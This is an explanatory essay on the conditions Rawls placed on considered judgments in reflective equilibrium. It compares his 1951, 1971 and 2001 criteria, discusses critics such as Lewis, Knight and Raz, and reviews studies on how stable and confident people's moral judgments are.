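# Screening moral judgments for bias: the conditions on considered judgments in reflective equilibrium

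## Why reflective equilibrium screens the judgments it starts from

Reflective equilibrium is both a method of justifying moral views and the state the method aims for. A person begins with moral judgments they already hold, looks for general principles that would account for them, and adjusts the judgments or the principles until the two agree. The American political philosopher John Rawls named the method, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he used it to defend a theory of what makes a society's main institutions just. It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, and many philosophers who never mention it are probably using it.

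Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace the idea, which is a little older than its name, to Nelson Goodman. He argued in the 1950s that the rules of logic and the inferences people are willing to make justify each other. He granted that this is circular but thought the circle a virtuous one.

Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who accepts the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that it would not be wrong to tell a lie that saves a life. To resolve the conflict, the person can either weaken the principle so that it forbids lying except where a life is at stake, or keep the principle and conclude that the life-saving lie is wrong after all. If they weaken the principle, they also need to check the consequences of the new version. For example, if a lie that prevents a crippling injury also seems permissible, the exception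 is too narrow and the principle has to change again.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Someone who adds an exception for saving lives and stops there has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium. They have considered only principles that roughly matched what they already thought, and have resolved the discrepancies. Knight sees limited value in this, because such a person could offer little to justify the principle beyond the opinions they started with.

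Wide reflective equilibrium is much more demanding. In Rawls's revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), it requires a person to consider every principle to which they might plausibly conform their judgments, together with the philosophical arguments for each. In the lying case, the person would consider the utilitarian principle, which permits any lie that does more good than harm, and background theories, for instance about how far social life depends on people trusting what they hear. Any of this may lead them to drop judgments that felt secure at the outset, and Rawls allows that their sense of justice may shift radically. He doubts that anyone can consider all of this, and in practice he compares his own theory with a few familiar rivals. He takes the wide version to be the one that matters for moral philosophy.

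Background theories can come from fields far from ethics. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine an inquirer called Oona, who believes that hard work deserves a reward. She also believes that determinism is true and that it rules out moral responsibility. If nobody is responsible for what they do, it is hard to see how anybody deserves anything, so her metaphysical beliefs bear on her belief about reward. Oona trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysical ones, and she ends up with a modified claim, that hard work entitles a person to a reward.

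### Why the starting judgments matter

Rawls said that the judgments we begin from, or the course of our reflection, might affect which equilibrium we reach, even though the method leaves so much room for revision. He declined to speculate further.

Knight gives a firmer reason to think the starting judgments matter. When two sets of principles and judgments are equally coherent, the method favours whichever set matches the judgments the person actually holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that a principle or theory, however elegant, changes the equilibrium only if the person deliberating comes to find it convincing. When prejudiced people examine a prejudice, it may therefore already have affected what they find convincing. The philosopher Richard Brandt pressed this objection in 1979, arguing that nobody had given a reason to treat a person's initial confidence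 in a moral belief as a sign that the belief is credible. Adjusting such beliefs to fit one another might produce only a coherent fiction.

Most defenders of the method reply that later judgments can override initial ones, though they disagree about whether the initial ones keep a weak presumption in their favour. Reflection alone also can't be relied on to remove differences between people. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models a community in which every member is sure to reach an equilibrium. Even with numerous constraints on how the members deliberated, it was surprisingly hard for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. This result concerns disagreement between members rather than error in their judgments.

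### Rawls's reason for screening

Rawls's remedy is to select among the judgments before adjusting them. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a philosophy course handout, lists this as the second step of the method, after collecting one's initial judgments and before proposing any principles. Rawls calls the remaining judgments considered judgments, those in which our moral capacities are most likely to appear "without distortion".

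Rawls provisionally compares a moral theory to a grammar. Native speakers can tell whether a sentence is well formed without being able to state the rules, and the linguist looks for rules that reproduce their verdicts. People likewise exercise a sense of justice long before they can state its principles, and the theorist looks for principles that would yield the same judgments. A linguist would not change a rule to fit a sentence that somebody garbled when half asleep, and on Rawls's view a moral theorist has no more reason to change a principle to fit a judgment that somebody made when frightened.

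Under Rawls's summary test, the person must have had the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly, or at least no desire to get the answer wrong. His lists of conditions are longer and changed over the years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each part of the test: the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls denies that these requirements are arbitrary. They resemble the ones we would use to pick out careful judgments on any subject, and when they are met, the common excuses for a mistake do not apply.

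For example, one of Oona's starting beliefs is that the current US economic system is unjust. She is not very confident of it, and on reflection she suspects she may believe it only because she envies the superrich or does not understand how the economy works. So she sets it aside before she compares any principles. The belief may well be true, but she excludes it because of how she may have come to hold it, regardless of its content.

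Rawls's reason for relying on the moral judgments he trusts most is also independent of their content. He calls these judgments "provisional fixed points", which we presume any conception of justice must fit, and his examples are that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He relies on them, while holding them open to revision, because we think we have examined these questions carefully and reached an impartial view that our own interests are unlikely to have distorted. But someone with the opposite convictions could sincerely say the same about how they reached them.

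### Lewis's open door

David Lewis did not screen the judgments he started from. "Our 'intuitions' are simply opinions," he wrote in 1983, "our philosophical theories are the same." He thought some opinions were firmer or more sophisticated than others, and that a reasonable goal for a philosopher was to bring them all into equilibrium. Beebee (2018) quotes the passage in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, and the context makes clear that Lewis meant philosophy in general, not ethics in particular. He was explaining why philosophers hardly ever refute one another conclusively, and rejecting the idea that any class of intuitions is unchallengeable evidence.

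He also had a positive reason for not screening out any judgments. He said that if our official theories conflict with what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room, we have not reached a real equilibrium. This is a fair point against screening, because a person may set a judgment aside for the purposes of theory and still believe it.

Lewis and Rawls seem to want different things from the method. Rawls wants to describe a capacity, so a distorted judgment is bad data. Lewis wants a position that a thinker can stably hold, so every opinion the thinker actually has is relevant. Lewis was also conservative about theory. Nolan explains in *Lewis's Philosophical Method* that Lewis thought a theory does not deserve belief if it disagrees with too much of what we thought beforehand. This policy seems modest for questions about colours or holes, but in ethics it would admit an inherited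 prejudice and then give it some protection. Lewis's defenders can answer that admitting every opinion settles only where reflection begins, and that the thinker may see a judgment very differently by the end. Philosophers still dispute whether moral judgments need to be screened at all.

### Weak screens, strong screens and two kinds of error

In *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) distinguish between weak and strong screens, or "filters" in their terms. A weak screen removes judgments made under conditions that are obvious sources of error, but gives no positive reason to believe the rest. A strong screen admits only judgments that there is already positive reason to believe. Rawls's screen is weak, so passing it does not justify a judgment. Justification has to come later, from the judgment's place in a wide equilibrium.

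Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath used a deliberately bizarre example to show that a weak screen can let in unreasonable judgments. Someone could judge calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain that morality requires us to kill at random now and then, and this would count as a considered judgment. Letting in an unreasonable judgment like this is a wrongful admission.

A strong screen ought to exclude the random killer's judgment, but it may also exclude reasonable ones. Knight considers his own judgment that no fellow citizen should avoidably starve. He holds it very firmly but finds it hard to name any evidence for it. Starvation brings pain and death, but those facts do not by themselves establish the moral claim. A screen that required evidence might exclude this reasonable judgment, which would be a wrongful exclusion.

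A single screening condition can both admit judgments it should exclude and exclude judgments it should admit, so making a screen stricter or looser does not always trade one error for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality and liberty, though without much confidence or a clear idea of what these values involve. A screen that requires confidence would admit the far-right commitments and exclude the hesitant judgments, even though the hesitant ones might later have found support from moral principles and led the person to reconsider the rest.

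### When a screen reduces a prejudice

That case suggests asking whether any given screen removes more of the bad judgments than of the good ones. A little arithmetic makes the question exact. It is an illustration devised for this reference, and none of the philosophers above proposes it.

Suppose that a share *p* of a population holds some prejudice and that everybody else rejects it. Let *a* be the pass rate of the holders, meaning the share of them whose judgment survives the screen, and let *b* be the pass rate of the opponents. Of the whole population, *pa* are holders who pass and (1 − *p*)*b* are opponents who pass. Among the judgments that survive, the prejudice therefore has the share

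*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

So long as the population contains both camps, this is smaller than *p* only if *a* is smaller than *b*. The ratio of holders to opponents starts at *p* to 1 − *p*, and the screen multiplies it by *a*/*b*, the ratio of their pass rates. Equal pass rates therefore leave the ratio unchanged, and if holders pass at a higher rate than opponents, the screen makes the prejudice more common among the judgments that count.

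Suppose that 80% of a society shares a prejudice (*p* = 0.8), and that 90% of its holders and 50% of its opponents pass the screen. Out of 1,000 people, 720 of the 800 holders and 100 of the 200 opponents pass. The prejudice's share of the judgments rises from 80% to about 88% (720 of 820). The table compares this case with three others that have the same starting population.

| Holders' pass rate (*a*) | Opponents' pass rate (*b*) | Holders left, of 800 | Opponents left, of 200 | Prejudice's share afterwards |
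|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 400 | 180 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 160 | 180 | 47% |

The screen in the second row rejects nine judgments in ten and leaves the prejudice exactly as common as before. A strict screen changes how common the prejudice is only if it rejects one side's judgments at a higher rate than the other's. The third row reverses the pass rates of the worked case, and well over half of the judgments that pass still express the prejudice. When four people in five hold a view, opponents' judgments must pass more than four times as often as holders' judgments before the view drops below half.

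If the prejudice is unreasonable and its rejection reasonable, *a* is the rate of wrongful admission and 1 − *b* is the rate of wrongful exclusion. The screen reduces the prejudice only if their sum is less than one. In the worked case the rates are 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4, so the screen does not reduce the prejudice.

These numbers are invented, and whether real conditions such as calm or confidence favour one side is an empirical question. They could plausibly favour the wrong side, because people who share a view with nearly all their neighbours have few occasions to doubt it or get upset about it, while a dissenter may well be hesitant or angry. The formula also covers only the screening step. A wide equilibrium may still remove a prejudice that passed the screen, if the later arguments are good enough and people listen to them.

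Rawls wrote that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the reader and the author matter, so shares of a population did not concern him. They become important when somebody pools the judgments of many people, as in versions of the method that start from surveys or interviews. But the same calculation can be made for one person's judgments. Knight imagines firmly believing that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and less firmly believing in a right to privacy, a limit on detention before trial and a right to a public trial. A screen that admits only confident judgments would keep the first of these four and discard the rest. Knight expects the resulting principles to permit almost any breach of civil rights in the name of public protection, contrary to most of what he believed at the start.

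## What Rawls required of judges and judgments

Rawls's first screen, published twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, was much stricter than the one in that book. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) he asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding, at least in some cases, which of several competing interests should come first. He compared the task to finding the rules of inductive logic, which tell us how far evidence supports a theory.

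Rawls first defines a class of competent moral judges, then selects the considered judgments from among the judgments they make, and only then looks for principles. So a judgment has to pass two screens, one on the person who makes it and one on how they make it. The principles succeed if any competent person who applied them to the same cases would reach verdicts that match the considered judgments in every case.

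### The competent judge

A competent judge needs four traits. One is normal intelligence, roughly as intelligence tests measure it. Rawls doesn't require more because he assumes that ordinary people have moral insight just as brilliant people do. Another is knowledge of the particular facts of the case and of what an average intelligent person would know about the world and the usual results of common actions.

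The third trait is reasonableness, and Rawls gives four tests for it. A reasonable person is willing to let evidence settle what to believe, looks for reasons on both sides of a moral question, and will reconsider an opinion when somebody offers new evidence or arguments. The fourth test is the only one of Rawls's requirements that mentions prejudice by name. Reasonable people know, or try to know, their own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings, and make a conscientious effort to allow for them. They realise that prejudice can influence even their most sincere attempts to get rid of it, but they do not give up and assume that it will decide the matter anyway.

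The demand for evidence can rule out even sincerely held beliefs. Later in the paper, Rawls applies the same standard to the inquisitors, who justified the Inquisition by claiming that heretics increased the number of the damned. He replies that no evidence acceptable to inductive logic supports this claim.

The last trait is sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Suppose a town has to decide whether a tannery may keep emptying its waste into a stream that families downstream drink from. The best-prepared judge would have both depended on a job at the tannery and drunk from the stream. Since nobody can experience every interest directly, Rawls allows judges to use imagination instead, provided they try to work out what each interest means to the people who have it. A judge who would happily drink bottled water should not conclude that the families' complaint is trivial. The judge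 must then set out all the interests together and treat each as carefully as if it were their own.

Rawls chose these traits because experience suggests that people need them to find things out. Intelligence, knowledge and reasonableness help with any kind of inquiry, and he thinks sympathetic knowledge is necessary for deciding moral questions fairly. He concedes that the tests are vague and that we could not classify everybody. But he thinks we recognise such people in everyday life and want them to decide a case when our own interests are at stake.

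It isn't obvious how many people would qualify as competent judges. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reject an elitist reading of Rawls and say that he counts any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education, whatever their social, cultural or political background. This fits Rawls's modest standard for intelligence and his remark that the traits often belong, to some degree, to people everywhere. But the other traits seem more demanding. Rawls has in mind people who show them to a "comparatively pre-eminent degree", and many educated adults make little effort to allow for their own prejudices. A society can also withhold a basic education from some of its members.

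### Why a judge's opinions do not affect their competence

Rawls does not assess judges' competence by what they decide in particular cases or which principles they accept. On his method, one reason to accept a principle is that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively. If we had defined competent judges as people who apply that principle, their agreement with it would be no evidence for it. He says we cannot define them this way "at least at the beginning of our inquiry", which may leave room for a different policy later, but he does not describe one.

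A drawback of this rule is that we cannot disqualify someone merely for defending a cruel practice. We would have to show, for example, that they are ignorant of the relevant facts or have never seriously imagined what the practice is like for its victims. Often that will be easy to show, but we cannot use the verdict itself as evidence.

Rawls contrasts his approach with ideologies. In his account, an ideology claims a monopoly on knowledge of truth and justice for some race, social class or institutional group, and defines competence by racial or social characteristics that have no known connection with coming to know anything. He took care to define it by traits that no group has exclusively. This rules out restricting a panel to landowners because they own land. It doesn't guarantee a mixed panel, since the people who apply the tests may be quicker to see reasonableness in those who resemble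 them.

### The seven conditions on a judgment

Even a competent judge can judge badly when frightened or misinformed, so Rawls also restricts which of their judgments count. The judge must be immune from all the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the decision; for example, nobody will punish them for deciding one way rather than the other. As far as possible, they must also have nothing to gain from it in any immediate and personal way. In the tannery case, these conditions exclude the judgments of an official whom the owner could get dismissed and of one who owns shares in the business. Rawls imposes them because fear and partiality are recognised obstacles to working out what is just.

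The case must also involve an actual conflict of interests, which excludes every hypothetical case. Preferably, it should not be especially difficult and should be of a kind likely to arise in ordinary life. Rawls wanted judgments about problems that people know well and have had a chance to think over. Requiring an actual conflict would exclude much of what moral philosophers now use as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts thought experiments as an important kind of argument in reflective equilibrium. Its examples include the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody diverts it towards one person.

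Rawls required that a careful inquiry into the facts come before the judgment, and that everyone concerned first have a fair opportunity to state their side. His reason was that a person who doesn't know the relevant facts could reach a just decision only by chance. This supports the inquiry more obviously than the hearing, but a hearing can also bring out facts. The families by the stream, for example, may know about illnesses that no inspector has recorded.

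Rawls requires the judge to feel certain of the judgment. He calls this feeling "certitude" and distinguishes it from certainty, which for him is a logical relation between a proposition and the evidence for it. Someone can therefore have certitude with hardly any evidence. He defends the condition on the ground that it seems more useful to study judgments that people feel to be correct than judgments that seem wrong or confused even to those who make them.

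The stability condition requires evidence that competent judges at other times and places have given the same judgment on similar cases. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest don't know, none of their judgments counts. Rawls thinks it unreasonable to have any confidence in a judgment on which competent people disagree. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, sees this as a precaution against relativism, and points out that it makes considered judgments, by definition, ones on which competent judges agree or nearly agree. Alican calls a judgment that meets the other six conditions a "sensible moral judgment". When competent judges are divided over a prejudice, the stability condition therefore excludes the judgments of those who oppose it as well as those who hold it.

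Finally, the judgment must be intuitive, in the sense that the judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. Rawls wants to use these judgments to test principles, and a principle cannot be tested on judgments that people reached by applying it. If a utilitarian judges the tannery case by adding up the gains and losses, that judgment is not evidence of whether utilitarianism fits our sense of justice.

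A judgment can be "intuitive" in Rawls's sense even if the judge has investigated the facts at length, reflected on the effects of different decisions, and used a common-sense rule, such as that people should keep their promises. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes that quotes Rawls's requirement that judgments be intuitive, argues that the method starts from judgments that are not justified by inference from anything else, and that these are indirectly the product of fast mental processes that trade accuracy for speed. That may well be true of many everyday moral judgments, but a slow and well-informed judgment can also meet Rawls's requirement.

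### How much Rawls claimed for these judgments

In 1951 Rawls said he wanted to pick out the judgments most likely to be correct. This makes his early screen closer to a strong screen than the later versions, although the reason for believing a judgment still comes only from who made it and how, never from its content. He also expected individual leanings to cancel out once the principles had to fit many people's judgments about many cases. That is plausible for leanings that vary from person to person, but not for a shared prejudice, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

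Rawls allowed a principle to override some considered judgments if it fits the rest, wins the free acceptance of competent judges and helps to settle disputed cases. In his example, people often blame others for characteristics that those others could not have chosen to change. When somebody points out that this conflicts with the rule against condemning people for such characteristics, they often decide that they judged wrongly. Rawls would like to explain the original error, for instance by a false factual belief or "a narrow bias of some kind", but he does not insist on an explanation.

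This step removes a prejudice that passed the screen only if competent judges consider the judgment and the principle together and feel that the judgment is the mistaken one.

Rawls also set aside the question of what causes considered judgments. His method didn't depend on whether they came from emotional attitudes with psychological or sociological causes. So showing that people hold a view because their society taught it to them would not be enough to exclude it. His conditions target only particular obstacles to good judgment, such as fear and ignorance of the facts.

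### The shorter lists of 1971 and 2001

*A Theory of Justice* has a much shorter list of conditions. We can discard judgments that we make hesitantly or with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain one way or the other. Rawls says such judgments are likely to be mistaken or to reflect too much attention to our own interests.

Rawls no longer explicitly mentions the competent judge, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt note, but traces of the idea remain. He assumes that people past a certain age who have the necessary intellectual capacity develop a sense of justice under normal social circumstances, and his general test still requires that the person had the ability to judge correctly. He replaces certitude with confidence, which seems a weaker demand. He also adds calm to the list, though in 1951 he had already dismissed judgments made under emotional duress.

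In Rechnitzer and Schmidt's version of the later conditions, a person can also meet one condition either by having some confidence in a judgment or by keeping it constant over a period of time. Rawls's 1971 list mentions hesitation and lack of confidence, but not constancy. His 1951 conditions did require stability, both over time and across competent judges.

Rawls also changed what counts as a considered judgment. In 1951 a typical one stated which interest should come first, given the facts, without giving reasons. By 1971 he wanted principles that would lead us to our judgments together with the reasons we give for them. In his 1974 paper *The Independence of Moral Theory*, he went further and said that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", from particular situations up to first principles and abstract conditions on moral views. The conviction that everybody's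 interests matter equally could now enter the process directly. This makes the ban on conscious use of principles hard to keep, because someone who holds a first principle as a considered judgment will presumably use it when judging cases.

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls again refers to ability, opportunity and desire, but words the conditions slightly more cautiously. We need only "seem" to have them, and having no apparent interest in judging badly can replace the desire to judge well. Confidence is no longer part of the definition, but Rawls discusses it separately when he says that we view some judgments as fixed points we never expect to withdraw, and quotes Abraham Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong. He also discusses judges again, now as holders of an office. He says the positions of judges, umpires and referees include conditions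 that encourage impartiality and judiciousness, so their verdicts can come close to considered judgments.

The table shows what happened to each requirement. "Implied" means that Rawls's general test could cover the requirement, although he does not state it explicitly.

| Requirement in 1951 | *A Theory of Justice* (1971) | *Restatement* (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal intelligence | Implied by "ability" | Implied by "ability" |
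| Knowledge of the world and the case | Implied by "ability" | Implied by "ability" |
| Reasonableness, including awareness of one's own prejudices | Not stated | Citizens presumed reasonable; awareness of prejudice not stated |
| Sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict | Not stated | Not stated |
| Immunity from consequences | Partly kept: not frightened | Partly kept: familiar temptations absent |
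| No personal gain | Kept | Kept, as no apparent interest in judging badly |
| An actual conflict of interests | Not stated | Not stated |
| Careful inquiry into the facts | Not on the list, but Rawls says we have examined our fixed points carefully | Not stated |
| Fair hearing for all concerned | Not stated | Not stated |
| Felt certainty | Weakened to confidence | Not part of the definition |
| Agreement among competent judges | Not stated | Not stated |
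| No conscious use of principles | Not stated | Not stated |
| Calm (not on the 1951 list) | Added | Implied by the absence of "distorting influences" |

When a prejudice is shared, as in the case of slavery, the most important omissions from the 1971 list seem to be the fair hearing, sympathetic knowledge and agreement among judges. Each required a judge to take account of other people's points of view, whereas a person can meet all the conditions on the 1971 list without consulting anyone.

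### Possible reasons for the change

Rawls does not explain why his later accounts of considered judgments list fewer conditions. In a footnote in *A Theory of Justice*, he says he is following the general point of view of the 1951 paper, and he describes only the comparison with linguistics as new. He did not restore the missing conditions when he revised the book in 1975 for a German translation. The revised English edition, published in 1999, keeps the definition of considered judgments, although it omits a nearby passage about changing those judgments, as *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* points out.

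His interpreters don't explain the omissions either. Rechnitzer and Schmidt note only that the early conditions were much stricter. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, thinks the accounts of 1951 and 1971 differ significantly, but he is concerned with how a moral theory can both describe our sense of justice and justify it. Alican traces Rawls's model from competent judges to imagined parties choosing principles and then to public reasoning among citizens, but is mainly interested in what stayed the same.

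We can guess at some reasons. Once Rawls had decided that only the views of the reader and the author would count in his book, he could hardly require agreement across a class of judges. The ban on consciously using principles was meant to prevent circularity. By 1971 he held that justification comes from many considerations supporting one another, so he may have worried less about judgments that principles had already influenced.

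In the *Restatement*, Rawls also argues that reasonable people will often disagree, because the evidence is complex and because their experience of life affects how they weigh it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that disagreement among competent people should destroy our confidence in a judgment. He now places agreement at the end of the process instead of the start. In the ideal society he describes, all citizens affirm the same conception of justice after reflection.

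The fair hearing and sympathetic knowledge are harder to account for. Perhaps Rawls thought that the original position served the same purpose. In this imagined situation, people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents or place in society, so someone who might turn out to live downstream of the tannery has a reason to think about the families there.

If that was his reasoning, the replacement is incomplete. The original position restricts how the parties choose principles, but Rawls also checks those principles against considered judgments, which come from real people who know where they live. Under the 1951 conditions, the families by the stream could not judge their own case, but they were entitled to a hearing. Under the 1971 list, we can still set aside the judgments of people who stand to gain, but we no longer have to hear them first.

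## Confidence and stability

Confidence is probably the easiest of Rawls's conditions for a person to apply on their own, since they only have to notice how sure they feel. Only the feeling counts, not the evidence behind it, as with the certitude that *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* requires. One resident may have studied a tannery's effect on a local stream for a month, while another has never thought about it. If both feel equally sure that the tannery should close, both meet this condition.

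Stability covers two things that Rawls put into a single condition in 1951: stability over time, where one person gives the same judgment whenever asked, and agreement, where many people give the same judgment. Either can exist without the other. A man may condemn gambling every week for forty years while half his neighbours disagree with him. A yearly poll may find 70% of a town against gambling every time, although many residents change sides between polls, if equal numbers move each way.

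### The case for each condition

Rawls thought that hesitant judgments were likely to be mistaken. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends the confidence condition on more modest grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we would ideally account for all our judgments, but practical limits force a compromise. The judgments we feel sure of are a reasonable place to start, and on this view we can return to the others later. Rechnitzer and Schmidt oppose screening but leave open whether it might help when time is short. They think moral philosophers are seldom in that position.

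Some evidence suggests that people can tell which of their judgments will last. Sceptics about intuitions often point to order effects, in which people judge a case differently depending on which cases they saw before it, and argue that we can't know in advance which intuitions will shift. Two studies in Wright's *On intuitional stability* (2010) suggest that intuitions about concrete cases are often stable, and that people can tell by introspection when they are. If that is right, checking how sure we feel about a judgment is a quicker way to test its stability than asking ourselves the same question again a month later.

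The argument for stability over time is mainly logical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, so someone who gives one this week and the other next week disagrees with themselves. Because the same person made both judgments, we cannot dismiss one as coming from a less competent judge, as we sometimes can when two people disagree. Unless we know that something distorted one of the judgments, we cannot tell which to trust. This applies only to changes without a reason, since reflective equilibrium requires people to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

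Rawls distrusted judgments on which competent people disagree. In a related passage that Knight quotes with approval in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the political philosopher David Miller doubts that we can tell whether a judgment is considered by examining only our own state of mind. He thinks we also need to find out whether the people around us share it and, if they don't, why. Knight goes further and recommends learning how moral views vary between societies, since this may show us how our own institutions have shaped what we think.

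But Knight would not let other people's views decide the matter. What a society agrees on may well result from factual mistakes, bad reasoning, self-interest, historical accident or brute strength. So he treats disagreement as a reason to investigate a judgment, whereas under Rawls's 1951 condition it is a reason to exclude one.

### Judgments that a confidence condition loses

Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that the confidence condition defeats Rawls's purpose. If we are trying to describe a person's moral capacity, it seems odd to discard some of the judgments it produces. We will probably reject many hesitant judgments during reflection, but that is no reason to exclude them beforehand.

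Rawls could reply with his comparison to grammar, where linguists ignore sentences that a speaker garbled. I think this reply works better for judgments made in fright or drowsiness than for hesitant ones.

 

A speaker's indecision about whether a borderline sentence is acceptable is evidence about their grammar, not a slip. Similarly, a person who half-feels that a practice is unfair may be reporting a real but weak part of their sense of justice.

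Knight doubts that confident judgments are a sensible starting point. In his example, two principles, P and Q, each imply a judgment on the same ten cases. Someone holds all ten judgments that P implies, but with little confidence. They are completely confident in one of the judgments that Q implies and have no confidence in the other nine.

Knight leaves the principles P and Q abstract, but we can illustrate them with a council that is letting ten flats, each with two applicants. P gives a flat to whoever needs it more, and Q gives it to whoever has waited longer. In nine cases the person leans towards the needier applicant and has no inclination towards the other. In the tenth they feel certain that the flat should go to a woman who has waited eleven years, although they also have some sympathy for her needier rival.

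If we apply the confidence condition first, only the judgment about the woman survives. Q fits it and P doesn't, so Q looks like the better principle. If we keep all the judgments, P does better than Q in nine cases out of ten. Knight doesn't claim that this makes P the better principle, because one firm conviction may outweigh many faint ones. He objects that applying the condition first settles the question before the person has weighed anything, and he finds it "bizarre" to treat the weak judgments as if they didn't count at all.

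Suppose, for illustration, that a judgment held with complete confidence is worth 10 points and that we add up the points for each principle. If each weak judgment is worth 3 points, P scores 30 and Q scores 10. If each is worth 1 point, the principles tie. If each is worth half a point, Q wins by 10 to 5. Which principle does better therefore depends on how weak the weak judgments are. With the screen in place, Q wins in all three cases because the weak judgments count for zero.

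Adding up points is only one way to weigh judgments, and it can exaggerate the case for P. If the person leans towards the needier applicants only because they saw a film about homelessness the night before, their ten weak judgments have a common cause and may deserve little more weight than one. We can find this out only by examining the judgments, but the screen removes them first. Knight drops the confidence condition and keeps Rawls's other requirements.

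Rechnitzer and Schmidt also reject the confidence condition, partly because hesitant judgments will sometimes be the most progressive ones. They quote the philosopher Sem de Maagt's example of a time when most people regarded homosexuality as a sin. Someone who judged otherwise might well have been hesitant, and the condition would then exclude their judgment but admit their neighbours' confident condemnation. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would admit even a hunch, provided someone is willing to accept it at least as a working hypothesis. They also worry that people who have kept only their confident judgments will be more reluctant to change them.

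Rawls made the dissenter's position harder in 1974, when he said that we must also have "conviction and confidence" when we revise our judgments. Under this condition, a neighbour who began to doubt the condemnation could not revise it until the doubt became a conviction.

De Maagt's example is imaginary, and many real dissenters have felt very sure of themselves. How much the example counts against the confidence condition depends on whether people in a minority tend to be less confident, which psychologists can test.

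### Do people repeat their moral judgments?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people in the UK and the US to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save several people by causing one death. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The analysis covered 288 people who completed both rounds and passed the attention checks. Of these, 241 also completed a third round about a week after the second.

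The table shows how closely ratings in the first two rounds correlated and how many people reversed their judgment, meaning their rating crossed the midpoint.

| Proposed act | Correlation, rounds 1 and 2 | Reversed, round 1 to 2 | Reversed, round 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 16% | 17% |
| Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 20% | 16% |
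| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 10% | 7% |
| Kill a patient to supply organs for five others | 0.61 | 8% | 6% |
| Kill one hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 16% | 15% |
| Smother a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 12% | 10% |
| Average | 0.66 | 14% | 12% |

On average, about one person in seven switched sides within a week. Roughly another one in twenty moved to the midpoint, and a similar share moved off it. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were not all small shifts around the middle of the scale. Most participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six judgments, but only about 5% reversed three or more.

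The researchers then looked for signs that people had changed their minds for reasons, in which case the new judgments should generally have lasted. But people who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness did little to predict who would change. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about at least one, but these people accounted for fewer than a fifth of the reversals.

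None of this rules out reasoned changes. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and one of the questionnaires had poor internal consistency. The dilemmas are also far from ordinary life, where Rawls wanted considered judgments to come from. Even so, the correlation matched the 0.66 that Helzer and colleagues found in an earlier study of five such dilemmas, and was similar to those for other measures of moral judgment. It seems that much of the instability was noise, and that asking people twice would detect some of it.

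Knobe's *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* reviews about two decades of experiments and concludes that philosophical intuitions are more stable than early studies suggested. Individuals' answers may still be unstable. An experiment that compares the average answers of two groups can find no difference even when many individuals would answer differently a week later, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

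Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not ask participants how confident they were in their judgments, so their study cannot show whether a confidence condition would have excluded the ones they later reversed.

### Why common opinions feel more certain

Koriat and Adiv (2012), in *Confidence in one's social beliefs*, measured both how confident people were in their answers and how often they repeated those answers. They gave 41 psychology students in Israel 60 statements about people and society, such as "Old people are a heavy burden on society". The students marked each statement true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They went through the whole list six times over two days.

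When students were more confident than usual in their first answer, they repeated it in 97% of the later rounds, compared with 86% when they were less confident than usual. This supports Rawls, at least on a modest reading of the confidence condition, because people who discard the judgments they feel unsure of will tend to discard those they are less likely to repeat.

Students who gave the more common answer to a statement were also more confident on average (79) than those who gave the less common answer (69). The larger the majority, the more confident its members tended to be and the less confident the dissenters. The pattern remained after Koriat and Adiv adjusted for differences in students' general confidence.

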